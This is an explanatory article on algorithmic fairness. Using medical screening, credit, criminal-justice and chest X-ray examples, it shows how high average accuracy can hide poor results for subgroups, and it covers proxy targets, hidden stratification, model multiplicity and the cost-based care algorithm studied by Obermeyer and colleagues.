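# Statistically Defensible but Ethically Inappropriate Model Outputs: Average Accuracy, Subgroups and Ethical Validity

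## What makes an output statistically defensible but ethically inappropriate

Hospitals, banks, courts and employers use statistical models to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as whether a patient has a disease, whether a borrower will repay, or whether a defendant will offend again. Such a model learns from past records, and its developers judge it by comparing its outputs with what happened. A good result in that comparison does not settle whether an institution may treat a particular person as the output suggests. Statisticians, computer scientists, doctors, lawyers and philosophers have written about this problem, mostly under the name of algorithmic fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, these debates apply "fairness" in its ordinary, contested sense, with no special technical meaning, to a new kind of decision.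 Similar questions arise for language models, the systems behind chatbots, which give advice and opinions to people who differ in what they want to hear and what they value.

### A model that is right for 91.5% of patients

Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen 10,000 patients for a disease, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The model is right for 95% of group A, which is 8,550 people, and for 60% of group B, which is 600. That makes 9,150 correct results in total, so its developers report an accuracy of 91.5%. The figure is correct, but it is far higher than the accuracy a patient in group B can expect.

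Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy in each group, and the weights are the groups' shares of the population:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

Training follows the same arithmetic. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers in a formula to lower the average "loss", a measure of how far the formula's output lies from the recorded outcome in each training record. If every record counts equally, one percentage point of accuracy represents 90 patients in group A and 10 in group B. An adjustment that gains one point in A and loses eight in B therefore raises overall accuracy from 91.5% to 91.6%, while accuracy in group B drops from 60% to 52%. A flexible model with plenty of data on both groups may never face such a trade-off, but when a model does, training favors the larger group. The entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the same effect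 in later stages of development, since developers often tune and validate a model by its overall accuracy as well.

Averages of opinions or predictions can mislead even more than this, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, examine language models that answer surveys in place of human respondents. They point out that a synthetic sample can match the population's mean while being wrong about every subgroup. If 70% of one half of a town supports a policy and 30% of the other half does, a model that swaps the two figures still gets the town's 50% right. Totals of harm can also hide differences between people. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, observe that two ways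 of testing a system can carry the same expected harm but distribute it very differently.

Accuracy also treats missing an ill patient and flagging a healthy one as the same kind of mistake. The table divides the same 10,000 patients by whether they have the disease and whether the model flags them.

| | Ill, flagged (true positives, TP) | Ill, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | Well, flagged (false positives, FP) | Well, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | Total |
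|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,200 | 150 | 300 | 7,350 | 9,000 |
| Group B | 100 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Both | 1,300 | 250 | 600 | 7,850 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 15% in group A (1,350 of 9,000) and 20% in group B (200 of 1,000). The false negative rate is the share of ill people the model misses, FN / (FN + TP), which is 11% in A and 50% in B. The false positive rate is the share of well people the model flags, FP / (FP + TN), which is 4% in A and 37.5% in B. This differs from the share of flagged patients who are well, which is 75% in group B.

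A model that estimates risk as a number is calibrated if, among the people to whom it assigns a risk of, say, 30%, about 30% have the outcome. Suppose the screening model assigns a risk of 68% to every patient it flags and 3% to everyone else. These scores are calibrated for the whole population, since 1,300 of the 1,900 flagged patients are ill, as are 250 of the other 8,100. However, they are not calibrated within either group. In group B, only 25% of the patients with a score of 68% are ill, and so are 17% of those with a score of 3%. In group A, the figures are 80% and 2%.

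The table also shows that accuracy can mean little without the other rates. If the hospital stopped using the model for group B and declared all 1,000 patients in that group healthy, it would be right about 800 of them. Reported accuracy would rise to 93.5%, even though the hospital would miss every ill patient in the group.

### Heterogeneous data

A gap like the one between A and B starts with heterogeneous data, meaning data pooled from populations or sources that differ in ways that matter to the result. Small numbers alone do not explain the gap, because if the disease looked the same in everyone, whatever the model learned from 9,000 patients in group A would serve group B just as well. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) begins with three examples of heterogeneity: patients with the same diagnosis who respond differently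 to treatment, hospitals that measure similar things under different protocols, and users who expect different answers from the same language model.

In the patients' case, the relationship between inputs and outcomes differs. A single model assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average outcome, whichever group they come from. As Bi and colleagues note, this does not require the groups to resemble each other. Group B can be much older than group A without causing any difficulty, as long as a 70-year-old with a given blood test carries the same risk in both. The data are heterogeneous when that condition fails. Bi and colleagues write the parameters for group *r* as

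$$\theta_r = \theta_0 + \delta_r,$$

where θ₀ is what all groups share and δᵣ is the group's own departure from it. If the modeller sets every δ to zero, the result is one model for everybody, and it is wrong wherever the true departure is large. Fitting each group separately avoids that error but gives unstable estimates for groups with few records. Most practical methods sit somewhere between.

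Another problem is that when hospitals measure differently, the same recorded number can stand for different facts. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, work poorly on dark skin, and *AI for health* (Varoquaux, 2025) gives them as an example of a device badly suited to part of its target population. A model that treats the readings as accurate reproduces their error, and collecting more readings from the same device does not remove it.

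When two users want different advice because they value different things, better measurement cannot determine which answer is correct.

### Statistical validity and ethical validity

An output is statistically valid when it agrees with the measured outcomes, to a stated standard, over a stated population. If the screening model is used in a clinic where half the patients belong to group B, its accuracy falls to 77.5%, even though the model is unchanged. Even on the same population, a model that meets the standard "at least 90% accurate" can fail the standard "misses at most a fifth of the ill patients in each group". Validity also depends on how the outcomes were recorded, because the output is compared with those records.

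An output has ethical validity when those who use it to treat people in a given way can justify that treatment to the people concerned. The term has no settled technical meaning, and other writers draw the distinctions differently. Ethical validity depends on how the output is used and whom it affects. An argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the use matters. If a risk score wrongly labels more Black than white prisoners as likely to reoffend, this seems unfair to the Black prisoners when the label keeps them in prison, but not when it brings them helpful services, even though the scores and errors are the same. It also matters who is affected, since bail set too high can be a greater burden on someone who is already disadvantaged.

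Specialists in educational testing have argued over a similar distinction for decades. The profession's official standards, which Shepard (2016) quotes in *Evaluating test validity*, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores "for proposed uses of tests". Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this definition conflates what the scores mean with whether anyone should use them for a particular purpose. Showing that an exam measures knowledge of biology very well does not settle whether a school should withhold a diploma from pupils who fail it. Evidence about the diploma rule, such as its effect on dropout rates, would not show how well the exam covers the syllabus. Cizek concludes that a sound meaning is necessary for a justified use but never sufficient.

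Messick (1995) takes the opposing view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treating validity as one overall judgment of both the interpretations of scores and the actions people base on them. Messick objects that narrower definitions leave out the social consequences of using a score. Cizek replies that nobody has produced the combined judgment Messick describes. Their positions are closer than this dispute suggests, because Messick separates harms caused by faulty measurement, which testers must investigate, from harms that follow "valid descriptions of individual and group differences", which he assigns to social policy. On either account, a score can describe people accurately and still lead to a use that needs a separate defence.

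In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) extend the testing debate to predictive models. They argue that a justified use needs at least validity (the model predicts what its designers think it predicts), reliability (its results stay stable across occasions and conditions) and value alignment, which they define as compliance with the collective values of the people and communities with a stake in the system. Value alignment in this sense is close to ethical validity but not the same, because a community can collectively approve a practice that nobody could justify to the minority it harms. A developer cannot solve this problem by choosing a better measure of accuracy either. Fazelpour and Lipton write in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that justice and fairness have "no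 natural formulation within a purely predictive framework".

### Four ways to pass the test and still go wrong

As in the screening example, an average can conceal a subgroup's errors in speech recognition. According to an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, a system that learns mostly from audiobooks may recognize standard speech accurately but perform poorly on accents, dialects and speech impediments. If most of the test recordings are also standard speech, the overall score will be high. Developers can expose this kind of failure by computing the error rate for each accent separately, provided that they have enough recordings of each and know which recordings are which.

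A model can also accurately predict the wrong quantity. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records show who was arrested again, and Coston and colleagues warn that a model which looks accurate about arrests may be quite inaccurate about crime. Suppose that 1,000 people return from prison to each of two neighbourhoods and that 200 in each reoffend. The police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and rearrest 150 of the 200 there, but they rearrest only 80 in the other. A model perfectly calibrated to the arrest records will assign the two groups average risks of 15% and 8%, although the real rate in both is 20%. Checking each neighbourhood separately will not reveal the error, because the model's predictions match the records in both. Detecting it requires another measure of crime. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported a similar substitution in a health algorithm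 that predicted patients' costs instead of how ill they were.

Acting on a model's prediction can wrong someone even when the model predicts the right quantity and is as accurate for the group in question as for anyone else. Better measurement does not help in such cases. A pension scheme that charges women more because women on average live longer may be an example, and so may jailing people before trial because of what they might do. COMPAS, the best-known risk score in American criminal justice, became notorious for a racial disparity in its errors. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether its use would be just if journalists had found no disparity. If a 30% risk score is exactly right, 70 of every 100 people whom a court detains because of it would have committed no crime. Neither perfect foresight nor replacing arrest records with a flawless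 record of offences would remove the objection that the state is locking people up for acts they have not yet done and could still decide against.

Narayanan presents the objection as a debate worth having and does not take a side on whether it succeeds. Defenders of risk scores can answer that judges also generalise from groups, often less accurately and less openly, so removing the score only replaces it with a hunch. That is a fair reply to someone who wants judges to make the same predictions unaided, but it does not answer someone who thinks predicted crime is the wrong ground for detention, whoever makes the prediction.

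Finally, people may legitimately want different answers but all receive the same one. Suppose users ask a chatbot whether to take a job abroad while their parents are growing old. Seventy per cent prefer an answer that puts the career first, and thirty per cent prefer one that puts the parents first. A model that always gives the career answer satisfies 70% of users, the most any single answer can satisfy, but it fails the same 30% every time. Bi and colleagues describe how preference alignment, the training stage in which developers fit a language model to human judgments of its answers, can compress diverse judgments into one objective. The resulting default may not even match the majority's view. Kutzner and colleagues cite studies in which models with no information about the respondent leaned towards the views of younger, better-educated and more liberal people.

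Not every disagreement is legitimate. A user who wants a different answer about the lethal dose of a drug has no claim to one. When the disagreement is legitimate, breaking the results down by group may show who is dissatisfied, but not what the developer should do about it. Giving each group its own standard answer risks what Kutzner and colleagues call flattening, in which a model reduces the range of opinion inside a group to a single representative position. Some of the 30% who put their parents first will belong to groups that mostly put the career first, and they would still get the wrong answer.

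## How high average accuracy can coexist with poor results for a subgroup

The screening model in the previous section was right for 95% of group A but only 60% of group B. The weighted average explains why its overall accuracy still looked good, but not why it did worse for group B. Perhaps one formula could not fit both groups, or the hospital had too few records from group B. Perhaps the recorded inputs carry less information about the disease in that group. Collecting more records would help with a shortage, but it would not make the inputs more informative. The patients a model fails may also have no label in common, in which case nobody knows to check its accuracy for them as a group.

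### One formula for two groups

Suppose a developer wants to predict an outcome y from a single measurement x, which averages zero and varies by the same amount in both groups. In 90% of people y = x. In the other 10% y = −x, so a high reading means the opposite of what it means for the majority. The developer does not know who belongs to which group and fits one line, ŷ = bx, by choosing the slope b with the smallest average squared error. Per unit of variance in x, that error is

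0.9(1 − b)² + 0.1(1 + b)²,

which is smallest at b = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The error is then 0.2² = 0.04 in the majority, 1.8² = 3.24 in the minority and 0.36 on average.

A developer who predicted zero for everyone would have an error of 1 in both groups. Compared with that, the fitted line looks useful because it reduces the average error by 64%, but it more than triples the error for the minority. As the minority shrinks, the average error falls while the minority's error rises. If the minority is a share p of the population, the average error is 4p(1 − p) and the minority's error is 4(1 − p)². At p = 1%, the average error is 0.04 and the minority's is 3.92.

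Real groups rarely have slopes with opposite signs, but the imbalance does not depend on that. If the minority's slope were 0.5, the squared error would be 0.0025 for the majority and 0.2025 for the minority, which is still 81 times as large. With a 90/10 split, the pooled slope is always nine times as far from the minority's slope as from the majority's, so the minority's squared error is 81 times the majority's.

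Developers often respond to such a gap by balancing the data so that each group contributes the same number of records. The table shows the effect of this in the original example.

| What the developer fits | Slope | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, 90/10 data | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| One line, 50/50 data | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A separate slope for each group | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |

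With balanced data, the slope falls to zero and the model predicts zero for everybody. The groups now have equal errors, but the majority has lost a very accurate model and the minority does no better than it would without one. Something similar happens in practice. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which presents a method for training medical image assistants, compares models that write chest X-ray reports. Several have small gaps between demographic groups but perform much worse overall than the best models, so a measure of the gap alone would rank them as the fairest.

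A feature that separates the groups solves the problem only if the formula lets the slope depend on the group, in which case both errors drop to zero. Adding a group indicator g as an extra term, ŷ = bx + cg, changes nothing here, because it moves the minority's line up or down without changing its slope.

### Too few records, and outcomes that are harder to predict

The pooled-slope example assumes unlimited data. When the sample is small, the fitted formula also depends on which people it happens to include. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, model the error in each group as a curve, αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of records from that group. The error falls quickly at first and then levels off at δ, which more records of the same kind cannot reduce. If two groups follow the same curve, the one with fewer records has the larger error.

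Chen and colleagues tested this on US census data, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40%. They estimated from the fitted curves that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

Developers usually pull a model's uncertain predictions towards the average so that it doesn't reproduce chance patterns in a small sample. According to Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), this makes predictions for a group with few examples less informative, especially for unusual cases, because they approximate the general trend. *Bias in medical AI* cites a study of deaths in intensive care in which uneven representation of racial groups brought recall, the share of deaths that the model correctly predicted, as low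 as 25%. It also notes that developers have trained most melanoma models on images of light skin from the United States, Europe and Australia, and that these models perform worse on darker skin. Melanoma also looks different on darker skin, so the shortage of examples coincides with a different relationship between image and diagnosis.

Some outcomes are harder to predict in one group than in another, however many records there are. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) gives several medical reasons. Breast tissue covers part of the chest in a frontal X-ray, so the image carries less information about the lungs. Ultrasound recordings of obese patients are of lower quality. Hormone levels matter to many diagnoses and fluctuate more in women, which makes prediction harder if they aren't measured. The paper also discusses a study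 by Larrazabal and colleagues, in which chest X-ray models did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), even when every training image came from a woman, so changing the balance of the sexes in the training data could not have closed the gap.

### Splitting the gap into bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues put these faults into one equation. Averaged over all the training samples that a developer might have drawn, the expected error in group *a* is

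$$\text{error}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a.$$

The noise N is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the recorded inputs. The bias B measures how far the developer's kind of model, averaged over training samples, lies from that best predictor. The variance V measures how much the predictions change from one training sample to another. The gap between two groups is then

$$\Gamma = |(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)|.$$

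The terms add exactly as written for squared error, but they must be weighted when answers are counted as right or wrong, because an unstable model that is usually wrong about someone will sometimes be right by accident. Differences between two groups in these terms can also cancel, so the groups may have equal errors for different reasons.

If the groups differ in bias, the remedy is a more flexible model. If they differ in variance, it is more records from the group with the unstable predictions, and if they differ in noise, it is new measurements. Chen and colleagues prove that when the noise differs, no model can have equal expected errors in both groups without either more information or some added bias or variance. In practice, equalizing the errors without more information often means making predictions worse for the group that is easier to predict. Petersen and colleagues call this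 levelling down and consider it especially undesirable in health care.

In the pooled-slope example there is no variance, because the data are unlimited. If the records show who belongs to the minority, the minority's error of 3.24 is bias, and a better formula removes it. If nothing in the records distinguishes the two groups, 0.8x is the best prediction from x. The same 3.24 is then noise, and only a new measurement will help. A developer who has not thought about what is missing from the records can easily mistake this error for an unavoidable one.

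Chen and colleagues applied their method to 25,879 adult intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Their model used clinical notes from the first 48 hours to predict which patients would die in hospital. Its AUC was 0.81, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 81% of the time. Its error rate differed between the five self-reported ethnic groups, but the differences did not follow group size. The error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, although White patients made up 71%. Differences in death rates did not explain the pattern either. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but the model's error rates for them were very different.

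The researchers then sorted the notes by topic. For many topics, error rates were similar across ethnic groups, but they ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 among cancer patients and from 0.05 to 0.20 among heart patients. Some of that spread may be due to chance. The whole dataset included only about 880 Hispanic patients, so few of those with cancer can have been in any one test. Still, a hospital can use the result to decide where to look for missing information.

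The census data also pointed to a group worth investigating, people in executive and managerial jobs. Among them, the model missed 41% of the women with high incomes and 16% of the men, compared with 54% and 46% in all other jobs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories might help. When they fitted a separate model to each group, errors rose in both because each model was trained on fewer people.

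Dividing a real gap into the equation's terms is difficult. A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data, but Chen and colleagues note that estimating noise reliably requires further assumptions about the data. So it is often unclear whether a persistent gap reflects a poor model or poor inputs. In a separate summary of the 2023 paper, Petersen (2023) describes finding the root cause of a gap as the largest hole in the literature.

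Errors in the recorded diagnoses make this harder. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis for 95% of young patients and 95% of old ones, but 10% of the old patients' records contain a random error. The model will agree with about 86% of the old patients' records, so the developer will see a nine-point gap even though the model is equally accurate for both groups. Petersen and colleagues cite evidence that label error rates in standard chest X-ray datasets are highest for the oldest patients.

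### Whether under-representation must cause under-performance

The evidence is mixed on whether a group with few training records will get poor predictions and whether adding records will improve them, though many developers assume both. In the study by Larrazabal and colleagues, models trained on few women did worse on women than models trained only on women, and the same was true of men. The networks were flexible enough to fit both sexes and could have distinguished them from the image, but training did not find the solution that was best for both. Petersen and colleagues, by contrast, found that replacing some of the men with women in the training data for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans slightly improved accuracy for both sexes.

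Petersen and colleagues reconcile these results by looking at how much the groups differ. Making up a small share of the data need not harm a group if the same readings call for the same diagnosis in everyone. If one group's records are also less noisy, training on them can produce a better model for everyone, which may have happened with the brain scans. A small share is harmful when the groups need different rules and the model is not flexible enough to represent both, or has too few examples to learn the minority's rule.

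Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested the assumption more directly. They took partly trained models and trained them further on eleven datasets of equal size, in which a subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The data included chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its further training used only their X-rays or none of them. The skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its further training included none from that source.

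The usual explanations did not predict which subgroups would benefit. Some subgroups that had been rare in the original training data gained nothing from a larger share, and neither did some on which the model had started badly. A better predictor was how differently the model represented the two subgroups internally, before the further training began. Alloula and colleagues compare cases that have the same correct answer and measure the distance between the subgroups' representations on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose that distance is at most ε, and that two models share the same internal representation but learned from different mixtures of the subgroups. They prove that

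$$|\text{change in subgroup accuracy}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{change in overall accuracy}|.$$

If ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mixture can move the subgroup's accuracy by at most two percentage points. But in the pooled-slope example, people with the same outcome have opposite readings in the two groups, so the distance is as large as it can be and the mixture matters a great deal.

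The measure also worked on two large radiology models. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, as the small distances predicted, while balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by about three percentage points. These effects are modest, and the comparisons use coarse categories such as white and non-white. The bound also concerns only whether the mix of groups in the training data matters, so a group whose images are harder to read can be unaffected by rebalancing and still get poor results. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their findings to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups. On this evidence, a group's share of the training data does not reliably show how well a model works for that group, so a developer has to measure each group's results.

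### Subsets that the labels do not separate

You can measure a group's results only if you know the group exists. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when nobody has recorded an important distinction between cases. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, some in the centre of the lung and some at its edge. A model can do well on most of these types and badly on one, and the difference will not show in the score for "lung cancer". The paper calls this problem hidden stratification.

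They used three techniques to measure it. In schema completion, an expert lists the important subclasses in advance and labels the test images accordingly, so the method can find only subclasses the expert thinks of. In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a recurring type of case. This takes less work but can overlook rare types. Algorithmic measurement clusters the test images and identifies clusters with many errors. Later researchers developed this approach much further.

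The table gives the main results. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model finds.

| Task and measure | Overall | A subset with good results | A subset with poor results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture, sensitivity | 0.98 | Moderately displaced fractures, 1.00 | Subtle fractures, 0.90 |
| Abnormal bone or joint X-ray, AUC | 0.91 | Metal hardware, 0.98 | Degenerative joint disease, 0.76 |
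| Pneumothorax, AUC | 0.87 | Chest drain visible, 0.94 | No chest drain, 0.77 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, and they link poor results to rarity, unreliable labels, subtle visual signs and misleading correlations. A subset with poor results is not always small. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% of the bone and joint cases, but the original labels marked only 60% of the cases with the disease as abnormal, so the training labels for them were often wrong. The researchers doubt that this failure matters much to patients, because the condition is rarely urgent.

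The pneumothorax result is far more worrying. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one. A model can therefore find most cases by detecting the drain. A feature like this, which appears in most cases of a disease but isn't a sign of it, is called a shortcut. It fails for patients without a drain, who are the ones still in danger and who need a diagnosis. When the model flagged an image with a drain, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for images without one.

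A radiologist found this pattern by reviewing the model's errors. Simple clustering would also have pointed to it, since 84% of the images in a low-error cluster contained drains, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster. On the bone and joint images, clustering barely separated the subsets.

### Gaps in current medical models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that such gaps persist in much larger models. The biggest gaps are mostly between types of disease, treatments or equipment, and less often between sexes or age groups, although skin colour is still a problem.

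In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of images and then adapt to particular tasks. With a simple classifier on top, the models detected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96. Among the smallest quarter of the collapsed lungs, the best model found 97% when a chest drain was visible. Without a drain, all eight did no better than guessing. Retraining the whole model helped, but the best model still found only 72%. The researchers describe the drain as "statistically valid for classification" but not the disease itself.

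In their data, a tube appears in 1,753 of the 2,379 images with a pneumothorax and in 266 of the 2,379 without one. A shortcut that ignored the lung and labeled an image positive only when it showed a tube would be right 81% of the time, but it would miss all 626 pneumothorax cases without a tube.

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five models that answer written questions about images. They asked 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays, and the correct answer was yes for exactly half. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, answered no for all 432 images with a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), often with a fluent description of the healthy lung. Both also missed every case in a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung. A version of Qwen2.5-VL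 ten times larger found only 4% of the cases in the first dataset, while the larger version of another model, MedGemma, found 57%, compared with 38% for the smaller version.

The paper's title slightly oversells these two cases, because the models' overall accuracy was only 52% and 53%, barely better than chance. Accuracy would be much higher on a more realistic mix of patients. Qwen2.5-VL answered yes to about 11% of the questions where yes was correct and 7% of those where it was not. If yes were the right answer to only 5% of the questions, these rates would give an accuracy of 89%. MedGemma is a better example of a misleading average on the balanced test. It had the highest overall accuracy, 70%, and found 95% of the cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but it also reported atelectasis in 68% of the images without it.

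More informative images would not necessarily fix the two failing models. Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity and could distinguish images with a pneumothorax from those without, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75 on the second dataset. The models therefore contained some of the information, but for unknown reasons it did not affect their answers, so at least part of the error is not what Chen and colleagues call noise.

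Kale and Bajwa found no significant gap by sex or age in a test that could reliably detect differences of about five percentage points. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that outlines organs and tumours. Its score differed by 1.2 points between men and women and by 2.8 points between good and poor images. But the model scored 83.7 on benign tumours and 68.4 on malignant ones, which are harder to outline. The paper also notes that most public ultrasound datasets contain no patient demographics, so nobody can check for many possible gaps.

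*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports broadly consistent results for brain scans across age, sex and race. The main exceptions were differences between scanner manufacturers, one of which, Siemens, had supplied most of the training scans. The paper attributes these differences to "distributional heterogeneity rather than systematic model failure". Even if that explanation is right, patients scanned on another manufacturer's machine may still get less reliable results.

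*FairGen* (2026) reports that standard training still gave better results for lighter skin in skin images and for younger patients in some brain MRI scans. Adding synthetic images to the training data narrowed these gaps, mainly by improving results for the group that had fared worse. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compared ways of adapting such models to a task, using one dataset, and found that methods that raised overall performance did not consistently reduce the gaps between subgroups.

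### Equally accurate models can fail different people

Developers usually have many models to choose from, and models with the same accuracy can make their mistakes on different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose two models are each right about 900 of the same 1,000 people, and no one is misjudged by both. Switching from one model to the other then changes the decision for 200 people without changing the accuracy.

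*Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2017) compared how well the COMPAS risk score and a simple count of earlier offences predicted reoffending among 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their overall accuracy was similar, at about 66% for COMPAS and 64% for the count, but they gave different predictions for about 32% of defendants. Each defendant either reoffended or did not, so exactly one method was right whenever they disagreed. That method was COMPAS for about 17% of all defendants and the count for about 15%. Among young men, the gap between Black and white defendants' false positive rates was large under COMPAS and almost zero under the count.

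COMPAS and the count use different information, but the same thing happens when one procedure runs repeatedly on the same data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 models on random resamples of the COMPAS data. All 100 predicted a new offence for one defendant, but they split almost evenly on another, so that defendant's prediction depended on which model the developer happened to keep.

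Cooper and colleagues measure this by the probability that two such models agree about a person, which runs from about 0.5 when the models are evenly split to 1 when they are unanimous. With a more flexible type of model, about half of the defendants in the test set scored below 0.7, meaning the models split roughly 82 to 18 or more evenly. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5. For these people the prediction was effectively arbitrary, even though the average differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small.

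This variation also weakens some of the published evidence of unfairness. Cooper and colleagues repeated the exercise on the field's standard datasets and found that most were close to fair once they took the variation into account, even before any correction. A gap between groups in one trained model may be an accident of its training sample. That is a good reason to test many versions of a model before drawing conclusions about groups, but it does not help the defendant, because the court uses only one version. Cooper and colleagues suggest combining many models and making no prediction when they disagree too much, which means somebody has to decide those cases by other means.

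In *Cross-model Fairness*, Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022) consider an applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate model accepts. The applicant could argue for the favourable result, much as a defendant gets the benefit of the doubt. They tested this on credit and income data by giving everyone the best result from any of the comparable models. Overall performance fell, especially with flexible models. The more the models can vary, the more people will get a favourable result from at least one, whether or not they would repay the loan. Sokol and colleagues therefore propose using only models that fit what is known about how the outcome comes about. A lender would have to justify that restriction with knowledge of borrowers and loans, because the models are equally accurate.

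## Accurate predictions of the wrong quantity

A developer who checks each group separately is still comparing the model's output with a record. In the medical examples so far, the record was usually a diagnosis, which is close to what the hospital wanted to know. But institutions often want to know who needs care, who will commit a crime or who will do a job well, and have records only of bills, arrests and old hiring decisions. A proxy target is a recorded quantity that a model predicts in place of the one that matters. Arrests were a proxy target in the example of the two neighbourhoods, where the model's predictions matched the records in both but were still wrong about the risk of crime.

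### Construct validity

Social scientists use the word "construct" for something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, social class or the risk of reoffending. Anyone measuring a construct has to pick something observable to represent it and assume that the two are related in a particular way. Construct validity is the degree to which the recorded quantity measures what its users take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms discussed in research on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between the construct and the quantity used to represent it.

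Jacobs and Wallach's simplest example uses income to represent socioeconomic status. Income correctly ranks a chief executive above a barista, but it ranks an artist with a large inheritance and small earnings too low. Construct validity comes in degrees, so they look for several kinds of evidence. A good measure covers everything that belongs to the construct (content validity) and agrees with other validated measures (convergent validity). It does not accidentally capture another construct (discriminant validity), and it predicts other facts that the construct ought to predict (predictive validity). Predictive validity differs from the usual test of a machine-learning model, which checks predictions of the target itself on new people.

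A measure also needs to be reliable. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching based on students' test results, and 96 the following year. A measure that changes this much is unlikely to track how well someone teaches. But even a reliable measure can be the wrong one. Insurers record medical spending to the cent, but that precision doesn't make spending a good measure of how much care a patient needs.

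### Equal illness, unequal spending

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients are equally ill, but group B has more trouble getting to a doctor. Each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year in group A and $1,500 in group B.

| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Yearly cost per patient, group A | Yearly cost per patient, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
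| 2 | 250 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | 50 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

A model predicts every patient's cost exactly, so it is accurate and calibrated in both groups. The hospital offers extra care to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000. The 150 patients in group A with three or four conditions qualify, but in group B only the 50 patients with four conditions do. Group B gets a quarter of the places, although it makes up half the patients at every level of illness.

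More data or a more flexible formula would not help, because the model already predicts cost without error. If a condition costs $2,000 in group A and $1,500 in group B, a patient with predicted cost *R* has *R*/2,000 conditions in group A and *R*/1,500 in group B. At any given score, patients in group B therefore have a third more conditions than patients in group A. Removing the group label would not help either if the model uses past bills, which already reflect the difference in access.

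### A care program that ranked patients by cost

The best-known real case has the same structure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programs give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

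The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for enrollment. A score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrollment.

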